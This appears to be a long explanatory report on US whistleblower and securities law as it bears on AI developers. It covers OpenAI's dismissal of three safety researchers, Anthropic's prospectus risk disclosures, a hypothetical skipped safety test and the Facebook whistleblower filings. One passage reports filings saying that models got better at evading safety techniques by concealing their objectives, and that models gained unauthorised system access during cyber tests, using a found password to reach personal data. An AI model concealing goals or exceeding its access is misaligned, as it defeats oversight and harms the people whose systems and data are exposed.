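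A researcher at a listed developer who tells only a manager can rely on section 806, but the report must be about fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), an employee of a listed engineering company complained that a colleague was letting fire safety designs pass as approved without proper review. The employee argued that this was fraud on shareholders, but an appeals court found the connection too remote for a reasonable person to believe that. An AI researcher who reports that nobody properly checked a model before release would face the same objection, but would be in a much stronger position if the report said that executives had told investors about a check that never took place.

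An outside evaluator has less protection. Suppose a nonprofit has a contract to test a listed developer's models, and one of its employees discovers that the developer is committing fraud. Under *Lawson*, section 806 would probably stop the nonprofit from firing the employee for reporting it. Section 806 would not clearly stop the developer from ending the contract, which could leave the nonprofit without money to pay the employee. If the developer is private, the evaluator would need to report to the SEC to be protected by Section 21F, which restrains only employers. A volunteer, or a researcher whose access to a model the company cuts off, may have no employer to sue.

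### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026 (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), and its shares began trading on November 19. Since the listing, an employee who reports securities fraud to a manager can bring a section 806 claim if the company retaliates, and Anthropic cannot force that claim into arbitration. Section 806 may also protect employees of outside firms that work for Anthropic if they report fraud by Anthropic.

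Filing a prospectus did not by itself make Anthropic a listed company, so it did not trigger these protections. An employee fired in early November for telling a manager that the prospectus misled investors would probably have had no claim under them, even though such a warning could have been especially valuable then. An employee who gave the warning in October and was fired in December could argue that the company was covered when it fired them, but whether they would have a claim is less certain.

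The listing also gives Anthropic's staff more to report, since a listed company has many more disclosure duties.

At several other AI developers, protection under section 806 depends on the parent company's status. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is listed, and section 806 covers subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed parent's accounts. Its many researchers in London may still not be protected, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* that section 806 did not protect an employee working abroad. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so protection for xAI's staff depends on whether SpaceX, rather than xAI, is registered with the SEC. OpenAI is still private, so its employees have to rely on section 21F and state law.

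### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Their dismissal became public on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

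OpenAI has added little detail since. It said on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo that reads, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

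The three published a four-page letter on October 8 that rejected this account. They denied leaking concerns about Astra, a new OpenAI model, to the technology news site The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. In separate posts they described what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
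- Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He said he never had. The letter added that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She still had access from earlier recruiting work, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it.

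Korbak's account conflicts with what OpenAI told Forlini, which did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. Either a manager gave Korbak a reason that the company later dropped, or the company was concerned about something else and did not tell Korbak what it was. A written explanation would have shown which of these happened.

Some evidence fits OpenAI's version. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company began its inquiry after a September article about Astra's design. The design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had given details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their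 personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. After seeing its designs in the press, OpenAI would have had a reason to investigate whether or not it disliked its safety staff.

Constantin reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Greenblatt. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, although it looks suspicious to an investigator. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether there was a leak.

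Greenblatt's organisation also had legitimate dealings with OpenAI. According to Nolan, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access to investigate the Hugging Face breach. It therefore matters what information the researchers shared and whether it fell within the access OpenAI had approved. Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but the exact details are still not public.

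### Would whistleblower law have protected them?

On the known facts, federal law gives the three little protection. OpenAI is private, so section 806 ordinarily doesn't apply, and there is no public evidence that any of them had reported to the SEC. Bullock said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and that in his opinion "it probably shouldn't be" protected. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts.

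Being listed would not have solved this problem either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had given information to a newspaper. The court held that section 806 protects reports only to the recipients Congress named, and rejected the argument that a leak to the press is protected because it might eventually reach Congress. The same reasoning would apply to a report made to a nonprofit.

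The researchers could have a better argument based on what they said inside OpenAI. They had reportedly campaigned within the company to keep AI reasoning visible and open to outside scrutiny, and they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. If one of them told a manager about conduct they reasonably believed was illegal, and that report contributed to the dismissal, California's general whistleblower law could apply regardless of what they told METR. Pressing for a safer design is not enough, since a worse design may be legal. California's newer AI law might also protect them, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

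If section 806 had covered the employees, the *Murray* ruling would have made their firings harder for OpenAI to defend. Once they had shown that a protected report played a part, the company would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A general statement about "clear policies" would not meet that standard, though records of a serious leak might.

In their October letter to Sam Altman, the twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13. As of December 6, no reply, lawsuit or official finding about the dismissals had become public. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But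 Nolan describes both inquiries as concerned with AI safety and security, and neither is known to cover the firings.

### Two earlier dismissals

Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child safety concerns. The product was a version of ChatGPT that could produce erotica. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. KFGO reported that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

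The timing alone can't show who is right. Even if OpenAI fired her for her objections, federal securities law would probably not have protected her, because the company is private and her reported concern was about risks to users, including children. It would have been different if she had told the SEC that OpenAI was misleading investors about those risks.

OpenAI also fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. The similarity to the 2026 dispute suggests that OpenAI's staff and managers have disagreed for some time about which outside conversations are acceptable. The similarity is weak evidence of retaliation, because a company that consistently enforced a strict rule against leaks would produce the same pattern.

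### Should outside safety groups count?

Supporters of wider protection first point to the weakness of internal channels, which work badly when the person receiving a warning is also responsible for meeting a deadline the warning could delay. According to a New York Times account cited by the House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The House Democrats said that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

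The case for outside scrutiny also rests on OpenAI's record of disclosure. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI also stayed quiet about an incident involving a German-language wiki until outside investigators found it. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch et al. argue that such a voluntary system lets a company share what it likes and hide the rest.

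These examples show that outsiders can find things a company has not disclosed. They are weaker evidence that employees need a right to send those outsiders confidential files, because the investigators of the wiki incident apparently didn't need employees to have one. A better argument for such a right is that a safety group may understand a technical warning that a general regulator would not. An SEC lawyer can recognise a false revenue figure, but may need help to see why a model's test results are alarming.

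Companies have good reasons to resist a law that protects disclosures to private AI safety groups. Details of a model's architecture could save a rival years of work, and a description of weak security could help a thief. One of OpenAI's engineers had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to fear spying. Congress requires the SEC to protect a whistleblower's identity, and federal employees can face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets they receive at work. A private group has no comparable duties unless it signs a contract. Anyone can also set up such a group, so a law that covered all of them would let an employee choose almost any recipient.

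Such a law could even reduce cooperation, because a company that expected every conversation with an evaluator to become a protected disclosure might allow fewer of them. The fired researchers had a related fear that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving METR less access. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

British law protects workers most readily when they report to their employer or to an official body on a government list. Workers who tell anyone else, including journalists, must meet stricter conditions, such as reasonably fearing that the employer would destroy the evidence, or disclosing an exceptionally serious failure. They must also have acted reasonably, which depends partly on whom they told.

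An American version could name a few qualified evaluators, bind them to secrecy and protect only disclosures of the information needed to explain a serious danger. This seems better than protecting disclosures to every private group, because it would address most of the objections about trade secrets and still give employees someone to tell when managers ignore a warning. It would not protect someone who handed over model designs unrelated to that danger. The researchers might have lost under this rule too if OpenAI's suspicions about the Greenblatt chats were correct, though Korbak would have had a strong claim if he discussed only the Hugging Face investigation with METR.

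### The bill to protect internal reports

In March 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced a narrower bill, the SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, to reverse the result of *Digital Realty*. It would extend Section 21F's protection to employees who report a possible securities violation to a supervisor or to someone else at the company with power to investigate. It would also stop employers from forcing these claims into arbitration.

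The bill would matter most at private companies, because section 806 already protects employees of listed ones. The researcher who told only a manager at a private AI developer about the lie to investors would gain a federal claim, with double back pay as a remedy and years to file. The safety executive dismissed in January probably would not gain a claim, unless her warnings had also concerned a possible securities violation.

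The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, and Congress has not passed it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

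## When does hiding a known AI risk break securities law?

The Grassley-Warren bill would protect more employees, but it would still protect them only for reporting a possible securities violation. Keeping a danger secret is not in itself a violation, so the strength of an employee's evidence depends on what the company told investors as well as how dangerous the model is.

### What the SEC has to prove

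Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's broadest rule against fraud. According to Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence*, a law firm's note, its key paragraph forbids two things in connection with a purchase or sale of securities: an untrue statement of a material fact, and the omission of a material fact that leaves the speaker's other statements misleading. To win a case under that paragraph, the SEC has to show that:

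- the company, or someone speaking for it, made a false or misleading statement
- the misleading part was material
- the speaker knew that the statement was misleading or was reckless about it (lawyers call this guilty state of mind "scienter")
- the statement was connected to a purchase or sale of securities.

Investors who sue must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to prove either, so it can act on a lie about safety before any accident has cost investors anything.

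State of mind may be the hardest part to prove at an AI company, because the people who test models are rarely the people who talk to investors. An executive who repeats what the safety team reported, with no reason to doubt it, has not broken Rule 10b-5 even if the report was wrong. But in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act require only negligence. Those parts cover offers and sales of securities, so the SEC can still use them against a company that raised money on a safety claim it failed to check.

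### Half-truths and silence

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel threatened demand for one kind it stored. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Holds That Securities Fraud Statute Does Not Proscribe Pure Omissions*, investors led by Moab Partners alleged that the company had concealed how much it depended on that fuel. They argued that it should have disclosed the threat under Item 303, an SEC rule that requires listed companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results.

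In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that investors suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. A breach of Item 303 alone is not enough. The Court compared a pure omission to a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child who tells them only that he had dessert.

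A developer that tells investors nothing about whether its models can help someone build a weapon has made a pure omission. If it says that a model passed 40 safety tests but leaves out the two that the model failed, it has told a half-truth. Cases in between are harder to predict because the Court did not decide how much more a company must disclose once it has mentioned a subject.

The ruling limits investors more than it limits the government. As the Court noted, the SEC can still punish a listed company for breaking Item 303 or its other disclosure rules. An employee who knows that a listed developer left a required fact out of a report may therefore have a useful tip even if no shareholder could sue over the omission.

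A warning that something might happen can also be a misleading half-truth if it has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue on that reasoning in *In re Alphabet* (2021), and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Investors made a similar argument about Facebook's risk statements. An AI developer would face the same problem if it warned that its models "could" escape from a test environment after one had done so.

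### Which dangers are material?

Most of the dangers that worry AI researchers have not happened yet. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had repeatedly and falsely denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and the size of its effect on the company. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect would be large enough.

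*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) later applied this thinking to a dangerous product. Matrixx earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from a cold remedy, Zicam, and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The company argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously held that the reports could still be material, since investors would want to know about a plausible threat to the main product. An AI developer likewise can't dismiss a worrying test result just because it is inconclusive. The argument for disclosure is weaker when the result concerns a small experimental model that contributes little to the company's value.

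### Promises too vague to count

Courts generally dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the ethics code that the company had promoted. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations and did not promise compliance. A court would probably also treat an AI developer's statement that "we put safety first" as puffery.

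Specific claims are riskier than general ones. The coal company Massey Energy had told investors it was committed to safety and cited favourable accident rates before an explosion in 2010 killed 29 of its miners. Investors sued, and in 2012 a federal judge let the case go ahead. Writing "we believe" doesn't always protect a company either. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

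### One skipped test

Suppose a private AI developer called Brackwater is worth $20 billion and wants to raise another $1 billion. In March, according to internal records, it released its best-selling model without testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the test would have delayed the launch by three weeks. The chief executive approved the decision by email. In May, the chief executive shows two investment funds a slide that reads, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release," and both funds invest.

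The statement is false, and the word "every" makes it easy to check. The email shows that the chief executive knew. The funds saw the slide while deciding whether to buy shares, which connects the slide to a sale.

Materiality is more open to dispute. Suppose the test had a 5 per cent chance of revealing a serious problem, and that the discovery would have cut Brackwater's value by 30 per cent, or $6 billion. The expected loss is $300 million, or 1.5 per cent of the company's value. Courts set no figure at which a risk becomes material, and Brackwater would call this one small. The SEC could answer, more persuasively, that the risk concerned the company's main product, and that investors would want to know that its chief executive lies about safety.

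Changing a single fact can destroy the case.

| Changed fact | Why the Rule 10b-5 case fails | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions testing to the funds | There is no statement for the omission to make misleading | Probably nothing while Brackwater is private |
| The slide reads "We take safety seriously" | The claim is too vague | A case based on any specific answer the chief executive gave to a question |
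| The skipped test duplicated one that the model had just passed | The omission is immaterial | Probably nothing |
| The safety team told the chief executive that it had run every test | The chief executive had no guilty state of mind | A negligence case, if there were warning signs |
| Brackwater skips the test in June, after the funds invest | The statement was true in May | A new case if Brackwater shows the slide again |
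| The chief executive told both funds about the skipped test before they invested | Brackwater misled no investors | Possibly a claim by customers, if it misled them |
| Only customers saw the claim | It has no link to a sale of securities | A case under consumer law |

The result in the last row depends on where customers saw the claim. If Brackwater had put it on a public website that the funds read before investing, the claim could be linked to a sale of securities.

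A tip that contains only the test log can show what the company knew about the risk, but not what it told investors. The SEC also needs the slide, or an explanation of which investors heard the claim and when. Many researchers never see what their company tells investors, which is a serious obstacle at a private developer. But they don't have to prove the whole case to be protected from retaliation.

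### Private sales, share offerings and regular reports

A private company that sells shares only to professional or wealthy investors usually has no fixed list of facts it must disclose. Investors ask questions, and can have the company promise in the contract that its answers are true. Fraud law covers whatever the company tells them, and it also covers other people who sell stakes in private companies. In September 2026 the SEC sued a fund adviser, alleging that it had misappropriated at least $1.27 million from private funds tied to SpaceX and OpenAI (InvestmentNews, *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors*, 2026). The SEC did not accuse either company.

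A company's duties grow when it first sells shares to the public, because it must file a registration statement with a prospectus describing the business and its main risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules require. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* explains that the Court contrasted this liability for omissions with Rule 10b-5. Buyers who sue the company under Section 11 don't have to prove a guilty state of mind. A developer therefore takes its greatest legal risk if it hides a danger at this stage.

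A listed company must update investors in annual and interim reports. Between reports it must promptly disclose certain events, but it has no general duty to announce bad news. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability the day after it files a report, it can often stay silent until the next one, as long as it says nothing misleading and insiders who know about the capability don't trade its shares.

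### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250 pages. Anthropic's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

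*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's executives had said similar things for years, but people who buy shares can sue over statements in a registration statement such as an S-1. The company also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Nolan also reports a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

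Other passages describe past incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Employees of a listed developer can check a statement this specific against internal records, which they can't usefully do with a general warning that AI may be dangerous.

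A company can revise its registration statement until it takes effect, and Anthropic's disclosures changed quickly. On November 2, Anthropic added in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, a change highlighted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In another amendment on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An employee who thinks a filing is misleading should therefore check the latest version first.

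Some readers still thought Anthropic had said too little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and treating the alignment of its models mostly as an ordinary business problem. He criticized the filing's tone and emphasis but did not identify a false statement, and no public evidence shows that the filing broke securities law.

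The SEC doesn't vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff can question what a company writes, but they have no routine way to learn about a test result it leaves out.

### The SEC's cases so far

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000 (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026), well below the threshold for a whistleblower award.

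Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that the company had claimed to eliminate human order-taking when most orders still needed human help. Presto settled without paying a penalty, partly because of its poor finances. The SEC did ask a federal court to penalise the founder of Nate, the shopping app whose contract workers did the job its AI supposedly did.

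Older cases from other industries are better guides to how the SEC might treat a hidden danger. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing knew by then that a flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had negligently misled investors. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

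In 2023 the mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The two cases show that the SEC will treat false assurances about physical safety as a securities matter. But it brought both after people had died and the danger was public knowledge, so they are poor evidence that securities law exposes dangers in time.

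The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He spoke amid fears of an AI investment bubble and did not name any company. WilmerHale notes that Woodcock wants the agency to focus on ordinary investors, so a false safety claim by a listed developer could interest it, while one made privately to two venture capital funds is a less obvious target.

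### The complaint over Google's AI principles

At least one person has asked the SEC to treat a company's AI ethics as a securities matter. A former Google employee filed a complaint in August 2025, and The Washington Post revealed it in February 2026 in *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges*. According to documents in the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google in July 2024 to help its Gemini AI identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, and Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests.

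At the time, Google's published AI principles ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The complaint alleges that Google misled investors because it had also included these policies in federal filings. Google denies breaking its principles and says it gave ordinary help-desk advice to an account that spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products. The SEC declined to comment.

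Google would find these principles harder to dismiss as puffery than a general ethics code, because they named particular uses that it would not pursue. Materiality is a bigger problem for the complaint. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a company of Google's size, so the former employee would have to argue that investors cared about the damage to its reputation, or that the request was part of something larger. The SEC would also need evidence that the people responsible for the filings knew about such work or recklessly ignored it, and one support request is little evidence of that. On the published facts, the complaint looks weak as a fraud case, though it may raise a serious ethical question.

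### Should investor law do this job?

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that a prospectus covers AI's potential harm to shareholders but not to anyone else. He draws on a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. The register includes harm to people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and to Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public.

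An AI risk can be far more serious for the public than for shareholders. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to a disaster that kills a million people and bankrupts its $20 billion developer. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and the expected loss to shareholders is $20 million, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value. That loss would be the same if the disaster were ten times as deadly, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. A court could still find the risk material, since a reasonable investor might want to know about any chance of ruin, but under securities law the deaths would matter only through their effect on the share price.

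Other laws protect the public more directly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public over the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it doesn't have to show that any investor was deceived. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns harm to consumers, according to *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

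Securities law may also encourage companies to say less. After Macquarie, a private developer that never mentions safety testing runs little risk under Rule 10b-5, while one that describes its tests in detail risks liability over a single mistake. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's prospectus lists a related risk, that opponents in court could use the company's public statements about AI's dangers against it. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a developer to replace "we test every model" with "we take safety seriously", which would leave the public knowing less.

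Defenders of this route can reply that the duty already exists. The SEC doesn't need a new law to demand a developer's records, penalise a false safety claim or pay the employee who exposed it. Woodcock said that where companies fail to make accurate disclosures, "enforcement will be present". Penalties on a company fall partly on the shareholders it misled, but the SEC can also charge the people responsible. According to the SEC, two-thirds of its standalone cases in 2026 included at least one individual.

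This is a good reason to use investor law against companies that lie about safety. It doesn't answer the objection about silence, though the SEC's disclosure rules give listed companies less freedom to stay silent. Commercial pressure also discourages silence. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and a developer that sells itself this way has to make claims that employees can check. Employees of a private rival that never promises to be careful have much less to report.

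## What did the Facebook filings reveal, and what did they achieve?

Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) had made many public promises that its employees could check. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave the SEC internal documents that appeared to contradict them. Her disclosures helped start an investigation by US states that ended in August 2026 with a settlement of up to $17.1 billion. But the states had sued under other laws, and as of December 6, 2026, the SEC had announced no case over what she sent.

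### The 2019 settlement

The SEC had already penalised Facebook once for misleading investors about the misuse of user data. In 2014 and 2015 Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, paid an academic researcher to collect Facebook data and build personality scores for about 30 million Americans. The researcher also gave the firm the users' names, birthdays and "likes", against Facebook's rules. According to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), Facebook discovered this in 2015 but for more than two years told investors only that user data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed". It also told reporters investigating Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing.

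Facebook paid $100 million, less than its average daily revenue, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC relied on fraud provisions that require proof only of negligence. It also alleged that Facebook had no procedure for checking its public filings against its own investigation's findings. An AI developer whose incident team never speaks to its securities lawyers would have the same weakness.

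Shareholders sued over the same warning. They blamed the Cambridge Analytica scandal for a one-day fall of about $100 billion in Facebook's market value in July 2018, according to *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by BLB&G, one of their law firms. Facebook had also just reported slower growth and rising costs, so the scandal was probably not the only cause. The shareholders also accused Facebook of secretly sharing user data with companies such as Apple and Huawei, in allegations reproduced in papers filed with the US Supreme Court (2024).

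A trial judge dismissed the case more than once, but in 2023 a federal appeals court revived part of it. It held that such a warning can mislead investors even if nobody yet knows how much the event will harm the business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The appeals court's ruling therefore still binds federal trial judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered.

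### How Haugen's complaints worked

Hendrix (2021) reports in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* that Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, filed Haugen's disclosures. There were at least eight complaints. In each, her lawyers quoted Facebook's public statements, compared them with internal research, and argued that the discrepancies had misled investors.

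The complaints, which CBS News published in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, claimed that Facebook had misled investors through "testimony to Congress, online statements and media stories" as well as its SEC filings. Including these sources gave the lawyers far more statements to work with, because executives say more about teenagers or hate speech in interviews than in an annual report.

The eight complaints covered teenagers' health, prominent accounts, hate speech, the ranking of posts, ethnic violence abroad, the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, human trafficking and the number of users. Whistleblower Aid filed two more in February 2022, on climate and covid-19 misinformation, according to *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors* (Zakrzewski, 2022).

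### The complaint about teenagers on Instagram

This complaint is only five pages long. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe the company's platform harmed children. Haugen's lawyers set three internal findings against his testimony:

- 13.5 per cent of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse.
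- 17 per cent said it made eating problems such as anorexia worse.
- One document said, "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

The research consisted of surveys and small-group interviews in which teenagers described how they thought Instagram affected them. Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own notes in September 2021. It said that some of the work involved only 40 teenagers, that the research did not measure cause and effect, and that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems.

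Instagram told CBS News that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better rather than worse. TechRound reports that Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, said it was "simply not accurate" that the research showed Instagram to be toxic for teenage girls.

Haugen's figures and Facebook's reply can both be right. Suppose that of 100 girls with an eating problem, 30 say Instagram helps, 17 say it makes things worse and 53 notice no difference. More girls would feel better than worse, as Facebook says, but about one in six would still feel worse, as Haugen says, and on a platform of Instagram's size that would be a very large number of girls.

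Facebook's criticisms of the method are fair if the question is whether Instagram harms teenagers. They matter less in a securities case, which depends on whether the company told investors something its own research contradicted. The complaint's main weakness is that it relies on a statement in which Zuckerberg described a belief. The SEC would have to show that he didn't hold that belief or had left out facts that undermined it.

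Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had made a remark that was easier for Haugen's side to challenge. Asked about the mental health of teenage girls, he said that research had found small positive and small negative effects. Shareholders who sued Meta in November 2021 challenged that remark, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín allowed the challenge to proceed. She reasoned in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that a person who reports research findings without saying "I think" or "I believe" is stating a fact. An AI executive who says "our tests found only minor risks" would therefore be more exposed to such a claim than one who says "I believe our models are safe".

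Haugen's lawyers also had to explain why investors would care. They gave three reasons, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Parents and teenagers who learned the truth might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. Regulators might impose costly rules. Some shareholders might refuse on ethical grounds to own the stock. The first two reasons concern profits and are much easier to defend in court. The 2022 complaints nevertheless relied partly on the third, that "some investors simply will not want to invest" in a company that handled misinformation badly, according to Gizmodo.

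### The complaint about prominent accounts

Under a programme called XCheck, or cross-check, Facebook treated celebrities, politicians and other prominent users differently from everyone else, although it publicly promised to remove content that broke its rules "regardless of who posted it". In an internal report from 2020, staff wrote that the company was not enforcing its rules against "a select few members of our community" and was reviewing less than 10 per cent of the content in the programme.

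Haugen's lawyers described nearly a million accounts and other entities in XCheck. The shareholders' suit cited a Wall Street Journal figure of at least 5.8 million users by 2020. Haugen's lawyers also cited revenge porn posted by a prominent influencer, which received 56 million views before Facebook removed it. A 2019 audit found that at least 45 teams were exempting accounts from the rules, and an internal review concluded that Facebook was "not actually doing what we say we do publicly".

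Facebook's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the programme created "an additional step" so the company could enforce its policies accurately. A second check makes sense for well-known accounts, because wrongly deleting a news organisation's report or a president's speech can do real damage. But Facebook's own figures suggest this check usually didn't happen.

This complaint looks stronger than the one about teenagers. Facebook had stated as fact that it followed a rule, and its own staff had written that it did not. Yet most of the shareholders' claims about cross-check failed. They knew the documents only from quotations in the Wall Street Journal and could not tell the judge who had written them, who had received them or what else they contained.

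A report from Facebook's Oversight Board, considered together with the leaked documents, led the judge to let the shareholders challenge two claims that the cross-check programme was limited. Facebook had set up the board of outside experts to review its decisions on content, and had told it that cross-check applied to only a "small number of decisions". In October 2021 the board reported that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming".

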